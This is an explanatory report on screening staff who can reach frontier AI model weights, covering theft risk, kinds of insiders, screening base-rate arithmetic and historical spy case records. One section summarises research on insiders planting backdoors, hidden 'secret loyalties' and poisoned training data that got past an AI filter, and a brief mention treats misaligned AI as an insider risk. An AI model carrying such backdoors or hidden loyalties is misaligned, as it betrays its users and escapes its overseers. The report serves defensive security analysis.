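# Insider Threat Screening for Staff with Access to Frontier Model Weights

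## Who can reach model weights, and what screening consists of

An organisation uses insider threat screening to judge how far to trust people who have, or are about to receive, access to something it must protect. Governments developed most screening practices for classified information and nuclear sites. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now have a similar problem because some of their employees, contractors and partners can reach files that are very expensive to produce and cannot be recovered once a copy gets out. An insider is anyone whose authorised access could be used to do harm, whether by theft, leaking, sabotage or letting outsiders in. Insiders may cause harm deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness.

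### Weights, and why a copy is final

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training on huge amounts of data sets their values, and the model's abilities depend on those values. Anyone who has the weights, some supporting code and suitable computers can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the usual starting point on the subject. It singled out the weights because a model costs far more to train than to run. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but can perhaps work that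 out from the weights. These cost figures are for models of 2023; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

While a model runs only on its lab's servers, the lab can monitor what customers ask of it, block dangerous requests and close accounts. It can do none of this for a copy running elsewhere. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that some further training can remove even the refusals a lab trains into a model. The lab also can't get the copy back, because files are easy to duplicate and it has no way to count the duplicates. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. Nevo doesn't consider the better-known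 case much of a security failure, since Meta was already giving that model to nearly anyone who asked.

A stolen model goes out of date, which reduces some risks more than others. In a commercial race between countries, last year's model is worth less each month. But Nevo argued that a model good enough to help someone do something terrible will remain good enough, whatever the lab releases next.

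### What each kind of access allows

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, explains that staff are a risk because they already have valid credentials and know the systems, so they don't need the elaborate break-in that an outsider has to plan. What they can do next depends on their job.

An employee with full read access to the weights can try to copy them, but few jobs require such access. RAND noted that most people who work with a model can do so through an interface that never exposes the files. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes a copy slow to move and easier to notice. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed particularly about how many people should have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

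Nevo argues for cutting the number of people with access because small individual risks add up. Suppose a chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees would not leak the weights. If each decides independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not. The result depends heavily on the 98 per cent figure, which is a guess about how well anyone can know a colleague. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak among the same 50 people falls to about 5 per cent.

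People who prepare training data or write training code can alter the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. The planted behaviour may be a backdoor, where the model acts normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a sign that it is working on government code, and then writes insecure software. The worst case they consider is a "secret loyalty", where the model pursues the attacker's interests without a trigger. They judged that current models could not do this but might soon be able to.

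An insider is better placed to poison a model's training data than an outsider, who can seed the public web with poisoned text but can't be sure that any of it will survive the lab's filters. The later stages of training use mostly private data, which an attacker usually needs inside access to reach, and an insider can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. The attack may need few examples. Anthropic researchers, whom Banerjee and Aarne cite, planted backdoors with 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters, well below frontier size. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge that had a full description of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Cruder tampering is easier to catch. Random changes to the weights cause a jump in the model's error rate that is noticeable when compared with saved versions, and a lab can look for a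 swapped file by comparing checksums, short fingerprints computed from the file's contents.

Some staff can loosen the controls around a model without touching the model itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists misuse by employees or contractors among the risks of models that labs run in-house, and a strong in-house model also increases the damage that one malicious person can do. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence reviews of their own conduct. They also worry about junior engineers, who work on the data and training runs every day and attract little attention.

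Know-how can leak without anyone copying a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. Because of such techniques, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival who learns them could save years. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They can also leak through eavesdropping. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

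A lab must rely on screening more to protect know-how than to protect weights. Technical controls that prevent anyone from copying the weights alone can replace much of the need to trust staff. The lab can also divide know-how into compartments, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as the central principle, but every researcher still knows part of it.

### The people a screen might face

Few kinds of insider are already hostile when they apply. The clearest example is an applicant using a false identity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes people who got IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some of them used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's laptops running so that the worker can log in from another country. Careful identity checks before hiring are meant to catch such applicants.

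Checking identity and qualifications does not expose a planted candidate who applies under a real name with real qualifications. RAND pointed out that an intelligence service need not train such people for a particular company, because employers in the same field look for similar things, so an agent trained years ago can suit a lab founded since. Nevo thought the method was rare and expensive, but could not estimate how often intelligence services use it.

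Someone who steals weights for money or for a rival may show warning signs in advance, such as debts or an earlier dismissal for dishonesty. Often there will be no signs, because the person is tempted only later, by a competitor's job offer or a plan to start a company. Such a thief will usually copy the weights rather than tamper with them. Banerjee and Aarne leave profit-seeking criminals off their list of main threats to a model's integrity because, they argue, tampering pays poorly compared with stealing.

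Recruited agents are harder to screen for. A competent recruiter hides who he works for and builds a story around what the employee already believes. Someone who wants AI to be open to everyone hears from a group with the same aim, someone who thinks that labs conceal dangers meets a sympathetic journalist, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast learns how a leak might slow it. The recruiter asks for trivial favours at first. Once the employee has broken a few rules, the recruiter can reveal himself and threaten to report the violations. Some states also jail or torture the relatives of people who will not cooperate. Nevo remarked that employers tend to imagine a stranger offering millions instead, and to conclude that their own staff would refuse. A background check that ended before the recruitment began would find no sign of it.

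Someone who leaks model weights for ideological reasons may do so without being recruited by anyone. Their opinions may well be visible at hiring, since people publish them. But so many people in AI want more openness or worry that AI is advancing too fast that an employer who treated these views as a warning sign would suspect a large part of the field.

Banerjee and Aarne write that saboteurs act out of ideology or personal grievance, or because a foreign actor has recruited them. Grievances mostly arise from the job, such as a lost promotion or a dispute over what the company is doing, so a manager is better placed to notice one than someone checking records before the person is hired.

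RAND attributed a large portion of insider risk to careless people who mean no harm, for example by plugging in a USB stick they found in the car park or leaving a password in published code. US government definitions include them, counting harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), which collects those definitions, argues that AI models with access to government systems now count as insiders too. The insiders discussed from here on are people.

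### The four practices

Under US federal security guidance, organisations should screen people before giving them access to a system and rescreen them afterwards under conditions that each organisation sets. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of a draft standard for frontier labs, adopts that wording. Screening consists of four practices, which differ in what they examine and when.

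A background check examines a person's past, usually once, before they are hired or given access. The employer, or a firm it pays, confirms the applicant's identity, searches criminal, credit and employment records, and speaks to referees. *AI Security Priorities* considers the commercial checks that most technology companies use insufficient against state-backed applicants. It bases this view on known incidents of infiltration. A count of how many such applicants the checks stop would be stronger evidence.

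Clearance adjudication adds a step in which an official decides, under written guidelines, whether a person may have access, based on material an investigator has gathered. ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes the two roles in its *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) and has agencies grade each position by its risk and sensitivity. RAND explains in a separate study that a US security clearance gives access to classified information, and that an applicant must have official duties that require such information and a government agency as sponsor. A lab therefore cannot grant its staff clearances for its commercial files. It can seek a partnership with the government or imitate the method with its own tiers, and the SL5 Task Force is developing both options.

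Continuous vetting, also called continuous evaluation, automatically repeats the search of records for as long as the person has access. Under the older American system, someone with a clearance typically went five to ten years without another in-depth review, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, and more than 725,000 investigations were pending by June 2018. An arrest or a bankruptcy in the second year could go unnoticed until the next review. Automated checks shorten that delay, but they still miss events that leave no record, such as a conversation with a recruiter.

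Behavioural monitoring covers conduct at work as it happens. Software can log who opened which files, when, and how much they copied, while colleagues and managers can report changes they notice in someone. A US executive order (ODNI, 2011) requires every agency with a classified computer network to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. Of the four practices, behavioural monitoring has the best chance against a person whose record is clean. Nevo put much of his hope in reports from co-workers, saying that somebody usually suspects the insider before the discovery, so much depends on whether they speak up. That observation comes from cases that came to light, and it doesn't show how often colleagues suspect someone who has done nothing.

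### Where the evidence comes from

Labs publish almost nothing about how well their screening works, so the evidence has to come from court files and official inquiries into spies and leakers, studies of whether criminal or credit records predict misconduct in ordinary jobs, validity tests of polygraphs and questionnaires, reviews of clearance and nuclear reliability programmes, and experiments with workplace monitoring. The people in those studies were mostly soldiers, officials, plant operators and shop staff, and an AI researcher with several job offers may respond to suspicion quite differently.

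The evidence on the labs themselves is mainly expert opinion. Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and two were specialists in insider threats. The interviewees generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but they gave widely varying estimates of how feasible bribery, extortion and planted candidates are for different attackers.

Companies have good reason to say little about their defences, because a description would help attackers, and RAND accepted that they hold information they cannot responsibly share. Nevo added that human intelligence has no academic community as strong as the one that studies cybersecurity, and that both sides prefer silence in cases of planted agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This may mean that thefts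 are rare or only that they stay hidden. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Outsiders tend to learn about the labs' defences through the press. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 on security reviews that placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The third is the lowest level that RAND designed to withstand insiders.

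## What any screen can achieve when harmful insiders are rare

Screening is limited because very few of the people with access to weights will ever do harm, so most of the people a screen flags will be innocent. Even without data from the labs, we can calculate roughly how many, whether the screen is a background check, a polygraph or monitoring software.

### How often a flag is right

The base rate is the share of a screened group who would do harm. Sensitivity is the share of harmful people whom the screen flags, and specificity is the share of harmless people whom it does not flag. A manager told that someone has been flagged needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are harmful. If a screen flags 80 per cent of thieves, it does not follow that a flagged person is 80 per cent likely to be a thief, though sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse.

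The PPV follows from the other three. Take N people, and write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The group contains b × N harmful people, and the screen flags s × b × N of them. It also contains (1 − b) × N harmless people, of whom the screen wrongly flags (1 − c) × (1 − b) × N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, N cancels out:

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

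This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simpler when written in odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that someone is harmful by s / (1 − c).

Suppose that 400 people at a lab can reach the weights and 2 of them would do harm. A screen with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent will flag, on average, 1.6 of the 2 and a tenth of the other 398, or 39.8 people. The security team gets about 41 names, of whom 1.6 would do harm, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 4 per cent. The odds that a given person would do harm are 2 to 398, or 1 to 199, before screening, and a flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8, to give 8 to 199.

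A flagged person is about eight times as likely to be harmful as before the screen, but a 4 per cent chance is far from grounds for an accusation. A pass is also informative, though less than people tend to assume. About 359 people pass, and on average 0.4 of them are harmful, so the rate falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 900. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found a widespread belief among federal security officials that someone who passes a polygraph is "cleared", and warned that agencies might relax other precautions as a result. According to Fienberg and Stern's *In Search of the Magic Lasso* (2005), the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, asked for the study at the request of Congress. Much of the study's reasoning applies to any screen.

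Such a screen classifies 90 per cent of the 400 correctly, but calling it "90 per cent accurate" is unhelpful because a lab that screened nobody and trusted everybody would be right about 398 of them, or 99.5 per cent. This is partly why the National Research Council declined to use the percentage of correct results as its measure.

The figure of 2 in 400 is invented, and the PPV depends heavily on it. If a chief executive can be only 98 per cent sure of each employee, as in Nevo's example, 8 of the 400 are harmful and about 14 per cent of flags are right. If the executive can be 99.9 per cent sure, the PPV falls below 1 per cent. The National Research Council described how an analyst might estimate the base rate for espionage. The analyst would start with the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, add the spies the government caught but did not disclose and those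 it never caught, then divide by the number of people who had access to critical information in those years. Two of those three additional numbers are guesses. The Council was still confident that major threats made up far less than 1 per cent of staff in the security agencies.

Because harmless people are so numerous, improving specificity raises the PPV much more than improving sensitivity. If the example screen caught both harmful people every time, its PPV would rise only from 4 to 5 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless people instead of 10, its PPV would rise to 29 per cent. A summary score can hide differences in specificity. On *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark that simulates a company with insider threats, the AI models DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B got the same score for their final verdicts. But before reaching those verdicts, DeepSeek had wrongly flagged 2 per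 cent of normal cases and Llama 81 per cent, so DeepSeek escalated three people for review and Llama escalated forty-one.

A screen that runs continuously needs a far higher specificity than one that runs once. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders on computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless case in a hundred, and only rare ones had a rate as low as one in a thousand. Suppose a lab used one of the rare ones to check each of its 400 people once per working day. It would run about 100,000 checks a year and raise about 100 false alarms.

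### Adding a second test

A lab can reduce false alarms by giving a second test to the people who fail the first and acting only on those who fail both. If the second test is as good as the first and independent of it, it flags 1.28 of the 1.6 harmful people and 3.98 of the 39.8 harmless people flagged by the first. About 24 per cent of the people who fail both tests are then harmful. But each test misses a fifth of the harmful people it examines, so the two together miss 36 per cent.

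The lab could instead act on anyone who fails either test. The two tests would then catch 96 per cent of harmful people, but they would also produce about 76 false flags, giving a PPV of 2.5 per cent. The National Research Council explained that requiring two positives raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, while accepting one does the reverse. A second test helps because it adds new information, and it adds less the more the tests depend on each other.

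Real tests are seldom independent, because the same facts about a person tend to set off both. An engineer who sends money to relatives abroad may stand out in a financial check and again in an interview, particularly if the interviewer has read the file. Suppose the second test therefore wrongly flags half of the harmless people who failed the first, instead of a tenth. About 20 innocent people then remain under suspicion, and the PPV is 6 per cent instead of 24. Tests can also miss the same harmful people, since someone with no debts, convictions or lies on their CV will pass every test that looks for those things.

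Doctors often screen with a cheap test and follow it with a more accurate one, such as a mammogram followed by a biopsy. The National Research Council found no test more accurate than the polygraph to use as the second step. The remaining option was a detailed investigation, which is expensive when the first test flags hundreds of people.

### An adversary who knows the screen

The example so far assumes a fixed group of harmful people whom the screen catches at a fixed rate. But a hostile intelligence service can choose whom to recruit, and if it knows roughly what a lab checks, it will prefer people with clean records. Suppose this cuts the screen's sensitivity from 80 to 20 per cent. The screen now flags 0.4 of the 2 harmful people and still flags 39.8 harmless ones, so only 1 per cent of its flags are right. Passing the screen barely lowers the chance that someone is harmful, from 1 in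 200 to 1 in 225. If a second test with the same weakness had to confirm each flag, 96 per cent of the harmful people would get through.

The lab would have trouble noticing any of this, because the number of flags falls only from about 41 to about 40 and the security team is as busy as before.

John Anthony Walker, a retired US Navy officer, pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. The National Research Council heard an anecdote that his handlers had told him to spy from the highest post that did not require a polygraph, refuse promotion beyond it, and retire if promotion became compulsory. The Council repeated the story as an example of deterrence. If it is true, the polygraph requirement kept a spy out of the most sensitive jobs without his ever taking the test, but it also left him free to spy from the job below.

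The arithmetic above takes the base rate as given, so it leaves out deterrence. A screen can lower the base rate by scaring off some harmful people, even if it can't detect them. The Council thought deterrence probably gave polygraph screening some value, but it found no direct research on how much. It also pointed out that fear of a false result may keep good applicants away.

### Where to set the bar

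Most tests produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as a fail. A lower threshold flags more harmful people and more innocent ones. The National Research Council illustrated the choice with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies.

| Setting of the test | Result | Spies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
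| Catches 80% of spies | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Keeps false alarms low | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Keeps false alarms low | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

The table's figures are calculated, not measured in a real test. They assume an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which the Council considered better than polygraphs achieve in practice. At the first setting, one in 200 flagged people is a spy. At the second, one in 20 is, and the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies, who keep their access.

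The same test looks excellent when half the people taking it are guilty. If 5,000 of 10,000 police suspects are guilty, and the threshold is again set to catch 80 per cent of them, 4,800 suspects fail, of whom 4,000 are guilty. The National Research Council found that the number of false flags per correct one depends far more on the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, than on the test's accuracy or the threshold. That number is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the Council's report, shows that raising a test's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the number to about a third of what it was, if the test catches half the guilty in both cases.

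Raising a screen's threshold indefinitely does not make it useful. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag anyone who matches a minimum number of suspicious attributes. As that minimum rises, the share of flags that are correct approaches 100 per cent, but the number of flags approaches zero.

### When a flag justifies action

Whether a 4 per cent chance of harm is enough to act on depends on what the lab intends to do. A simple rule is to restrict someone's access when p × L > C, where p is the probability of harm, L is the loss that the restriction would avert, and C is the loss from restricting an innocent person. (Strictly, the right-hand side should be (1 − p) × C, since the lab incurs that loss only if the person is innocent, but the difference is negligible when p is small.) The National Research Council set out a general version, which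 minimises the combined expected loss from restricting innocent people and failing to restrict harmful ones.

To illustrate the rule, suppose that a harmful insider whom nobody stops would cost the lab $100 million on average, allowing for thefts that fail, and that an extra interview would stop one such person in ten. Interviewing a harmful insider would then avert an average loss of $10 million. At a PPV of about 4 per cent, that is nearly $400,000 per flagged employee, so the interview is easily worth holding if it costs $5,000 in time and annoyance. It would still be worth holding at a PPV of 1 per cent, and even for people with no flag, since half a per cent of $10 million is $50,000. When a measure is this cheap, a lab may do better to apply it to everyone with access, which also avoids singling people out.

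Dismissing a harmful employee averts the full $100 million loss, so dismissing a flagged employee has an expected benefit of nearly $4 million. Suppose that dismissing an innocent researcher costs $5 million, counting the lost work, the search for a replacement and the colleagues who leave in protest. The expected cost of dismissal is then slightly higher than the expected benefit, but if the loss averted were $1 billion, the benefit would be higher.

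The better argument against dismissal is that the lab can do something milder first. L should count only the loss that a measure averts beyond what the next mildest measure would avert. If suspending a flagged person's access to weights during an investigation removes 90 per cent of the danger, then also dismissing the person is worth only about $400,000, or $4 million if the loss is $1 billion. The investigation also changes p, because it should clear most of the 40 innocent people and may turn up evidence that would justify dismissing someone by any calculation. If the lab dismissed everyone at the first flag, it would lose a tenth of the team to remove 1.6 harmful people.

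If L is large enough, this result no longer holds. But an L that large would also justify taking access away from people who passed, because 1/900 of such a loss is still a lot of money. A lab that expects losses on that scale has a stronger case for removing nearly everyone's access to the weights than for screening its staff.

Measures that look mild can also be severe. The National Research Council cites an official commission's finding that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers practically suspended, some of them for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". Such harm should be counted in C. The Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a trigger for investigation, never as grounds for a personnel decision. It also noted that errors do less harm with applicants than with staff, because applicants have not yet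 acquired skills that the employer would miss. Employers can therefore act on weaker evidence when hiring, although a rare specialist who loses a job offer may struggle to find a similar one.

The National Research Council itself advised against basing polygraph policy on a formal cost-benefit calculation, because the evidence for many of the inputs was weak and it saw no scientific way to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It thought the loss per undetected spy was the hardest input to estimate, since some spies do almost no damage and others do an enormous amount. The rule is more useful for ranking measures, as with the interview and the dismissal, than for finding exactly when a measure becomes worthwhile.

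### Why accuracy is hard to measure

The sensitivity of 80 per cent and specificity of 90 per cent were also assumptions. To measure them, a researcher would have to know which people were harmful, including those the screen rejected. Employers do not find out what rejected applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives hiring as an example.

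The absence of rejected applicants distorts what staff records show. Suppose a lab turns away most applicants with large debts but makes exceptions for those with outstanding references. The debtors it hires may then be as trustworthy as their colleagues, and an analyst who studied only the staff would conclude that debt doesn't matter. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains formally that a model trained on such data estimates the risk among people with a given record whom someone chose to let in, which may differ from the risk among everyone with that record. Retraining on fresh data does not necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the new data contain only people whom the model accepted and who turned out well, so retraining pushes the model to its most extreme setting.

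Acting on a flag against an existing employee can also hide whether the flag was correct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict, because a jailed defendant can't miss a trial. If a lab removes a flagged employee's access, that employee can't steal the weights. The record will show a flag with no theft, and an analyst would count the flag as a false alarm even if it was correct.

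*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* offers a partial remedy that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers, since a lenient one accepts some people whom a strict one would have rejected. The National Research Council suggested another, which is to compare the later conduct of employees who had scored differently on a pre-employment test, but it knew of no study that had done so. Both approaches need a fair number of harmful outcomes, and insider thefts are too rare for any one employer to have enough.

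Even for people who do get access, the records include only the harm that someone discovered. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes the outcome a decision-maker cares about, such as reoffending, from the proxy in the data, such as re-arrest. In security work, this gap can make a screen look more accurate than it is, because investigators look hardest at the people it flags. If a screen flags five of ten harmful insiders, and investigators expose all five but only one of the others, the records will show six insiders and five correct flags. The screen's sensitivity will appear to be 83 per cent when it is actually 50 per cent.

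The definition of harm can also shift. Among the first 2,000 people to take the Department of Energy's screening polygraph, 85 showed a suspicious response, and all 85 then admitted a minor infraction, such as "pillow talk". Some in the programme took this as proof of high accuracy. But officials also told the National Research Council that the aim was to find serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 were false alarms, unless some were hiding something worse. The Council had also heard many times that almost everyone with a clearance has committed a minor infraction, so examiners might have obtained plenty of admissions from the people who passed if they had questioned them just as hard.

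The last difficulty is that investigators who look for traits that known culprits share will find some that are shared only by chance. If they check five culprits for 100 traits that have nothing to do with theft, each found in one employee in five, about six of those traits will appear in at least three of the culprits. Each will look like a warning sign, because it will be at least three times as common among the culprits as among their colleagues. A fair test would apply the list to new cases that weren't used to draw it up. The National Research Council warned that a rule judged on the data that produced it will usually look better than it is, perhaps much better, unless there are at least ten times as many cases as candidate traits. Medical studies of this kind typically have several hundred patients in each group, but 139 Americans were charged with spying in more than fifty years.

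## Case records of spies, leakers and saboteurs

Most lists of insider warning signs come from the case files of people who were caught. Since the 1980s, researchers in the United States and Britain have used court papers, press reports and interviews to count how many offenders had debts, grievances or worried colleagues. These counts help show when insiders turn and who notices, but they are much weaker evidence about which of a lab's current employees are dangerous.

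### The main collections

PERSEREC, a US defence research centre founded after the Walker case, has the longest series of case records. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 spies, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) brought the total to 209. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covered people who removed Defense Department material, whether or not they passed it on, and recorded 392 variables for each case.

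In Project Slammer, staff from eight US agencies interviewed convicted spies. According to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, the interviews averaged 14 hours, and the teams also spoke to 38 relatives, co-workers and others close to 26 of the spies. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published its *Insider Data Collection Study* in 2013. CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University, started a case database with the US Secret Service in 2002, which grew from about 150 cases to more than 1,000. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Study* (2005) reports on the sabotage cases in the database.

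| Collection | Cases | Period | What put a case in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig | 209 Americans | 1947 to 2015 | Conviction, prosecution or clear evidence of espionage or a related offence |
| Jaros and colleagues | 83 people | Arrest after November 1985, conviction by the end of 2017 | Conviction or guilty plea for taking Defense Department material |
| Project Slammer | 45 American spies | Interviews from 1985 to 1998 | Conviction, followed by an interview |
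| CPNI | About 120 British cases | About five years, to 2012 | Insider acts in public and private organisations |
| CERT sabotage study | 49 cases | 1996 to 2002 | A main aim of sabotaging the organisation or harming a person |

All these records leave out insiders who were never discovered, and those who were caught may be unusually clumsy. Of the spies in Herbig's collection who began in the 1980s, 39 per cent never passed anything on. Many were young servicemen who tried to sell secrets for quick money. Records of commercial cases also leave out some insiders who were discovered, because companies often keep quiet about them. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* lists the usual reasons: too little damage to justify a prosecution, too little evidence, and fear of bad publicity.

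The collections also mix very different offences. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, which draws on its case files, covers fraud and illegal searches of records alongside sabotage and the theft of sensitive information. In Herbig's most recent group, the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 43 per cent had no security clearance while they spied. The group includes a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. Some of those without clearances helped a spouse or friend who had one, and others reported on immigrant communities without handling any secrets. An average over such a group may not describe an engineer with access to model weights.

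### When insiders turn

CPNI found that only 6 per cent of its insiders joined their organisation intending to abuse their access. Another 76 per cent acted on their own initiative after joining, and outsiders recruited or exploited 15 per cent. The US Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) similarly concluded that spies "almost invariably" thought of espionage only once they held a position of trust, and it recommended more attention to checks on existing staff. Half the American spies in Herbig's most recent group were at least 40 when they started spying.

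A background check at hiring therefore examines most future insiders before there is anything to find. The check can still be useful. The low share of infiltrators could partly be the result of good screening, since applicants who were turned away never became insiders. Infiltrators may also be harder to catch than people who turn later.

Ana Montes's case shows how much damage one infiltrator can do. A fellow graduate student, Marta Velazquez, recruited her for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s. In March 1985 the two travelled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes then joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency under her own name, became its top analyst on Cuba, and reported to Havana for about 17 years. Percentages based on case counts don't reflect the damage each person did, because they give Montes the same weight as a serviceman whom the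 FBI arrested on his first attempt.

### Money, grievances and worried colleagues

Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 33 per cent of the 209 spies, and of greed or a wish for more money for 17 per cent. Money was the sole or main motive for 63 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 37 per cent of those who began later. In the later group, loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common, at 35 per cent. Few spies became rich, and 68 per cent of the recent ones whose payment is known received nothing. Herbig recorded unexplained wealth in 21 per cent of all cases, but it appears only after the spying has begun, so it can help to catch spies but not to screen applicants.

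Jaros and colleagues compared their offenders' conduct before arrest with the official grounds for refusing a clearance, and found that financial problems and alcohol were among the grounds that matched least often. Yet Shaw and Sellers cite a count of 24 convicted spies in which 20 had difficulties with alcohol. The results probably differ partly because Jaros and colleagues relied on public sources, which often omit a person's drinking or money problems. The most common matches in the Jaros data were foreign ties, personal conduct and the mishandling of protected information, but mishandling is so close to the crime itself that it gives little advance warning.

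Grievances matter more in sabotage than in theft. The U.S. Secret Service reported that a negative event at work triggered most of the 49 sabotage cases. Resentment was the main motive for only 15 per cent of the recent spies Herbig studied, and CPNI gave revenge as the main motive in 6 per cent of its cases. Some of this difference arises because the sabotage study included only people who meant to do harm. The difference still suggests that a lab should expect someone who corrupts a training run to have a different history from someone who copies weights to take to a new job. CERT's later work on stolen intellectual property found that more than half of the thieves took the material within about a month of leaving.

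The case records only partly support Nevo's claim that somebody usually suspects the insider. Jaros and colleagues found that other people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, in 32 of 83 cases (39 per cent). The true share is probably higher, because public sources would not record every private suspicion. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had told someone other than an accomplice or handler. The Slammer interviewers heard much the same and recommended talking to former spouses, lovers and close friends in any investigation. They also learned that some spies had thought about giving themselves up but could find no safe way to ask what would happen if they did.

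### Why a common trait may not be a warning sign

The main flaw in all these figures is that they describe only offenders. To know whether debt is a warning sign, a lab also needs to know what share of harmless employees with the same access are in debt. A trait, like a flag from a screen, multiplies the odds that someone is harmful. The multiplier is the share of offenders who have the trait divided by the share of harmless colleagues who do.

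Herbig's figure for debt trouble among spies is 33 per cent, but the case files don't show how common it is among their harmless colleagues. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy and 10 per cent of harmless colleagues have debt trouble, it is 3.3 times as common among spies, and about one indebted employee in 300 is a spy. If 33 per cent of harmless colleagues have it, debt doesn't help identify spies. If half of them do, indebted employees are less likely than the rest to be spies.

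A trait may also be common among offenders because the offence requires it. An IT World Canada report on research into insider sabotage claimed that "potential troublemakers should be easy to spot" and mentioned that 86 per cent of the offenders held technical positions. But people need technical access to sabotage a computer system, so the figure may only reflect who had the opportunity.

Herbig's data allow a rough correction for how many men and women had access. The recent group contains 61 men and 6 women, or about ten to one. Herbig notes that about four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets. Dividing ten by four suggests that a man with access was about two and a half times as likely to spy as a woman with access. This estimate is shaky because it rests on six women and many of the 67 had no access of their own.

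The traits common among spies also change over time. Of the spies who began in the 1980s, 56 per cent were under 30 and nearly half were in the military. Among those who began later, only 16 per cent were under 30 and about a quarter were in the military. A security office that had learned from the first group to watch young soldiers short of money would have missed most of the second.

Investigators also search an offender's life far more thoroughly than an innocent colleague's. Fourteen hours of questions about childhood, marriage, health and work would turn up something troubling about many people who have never stolen anything. The researchers who code the files know each person is guilty, so they may read an ordinary quarrel as a warning sign.

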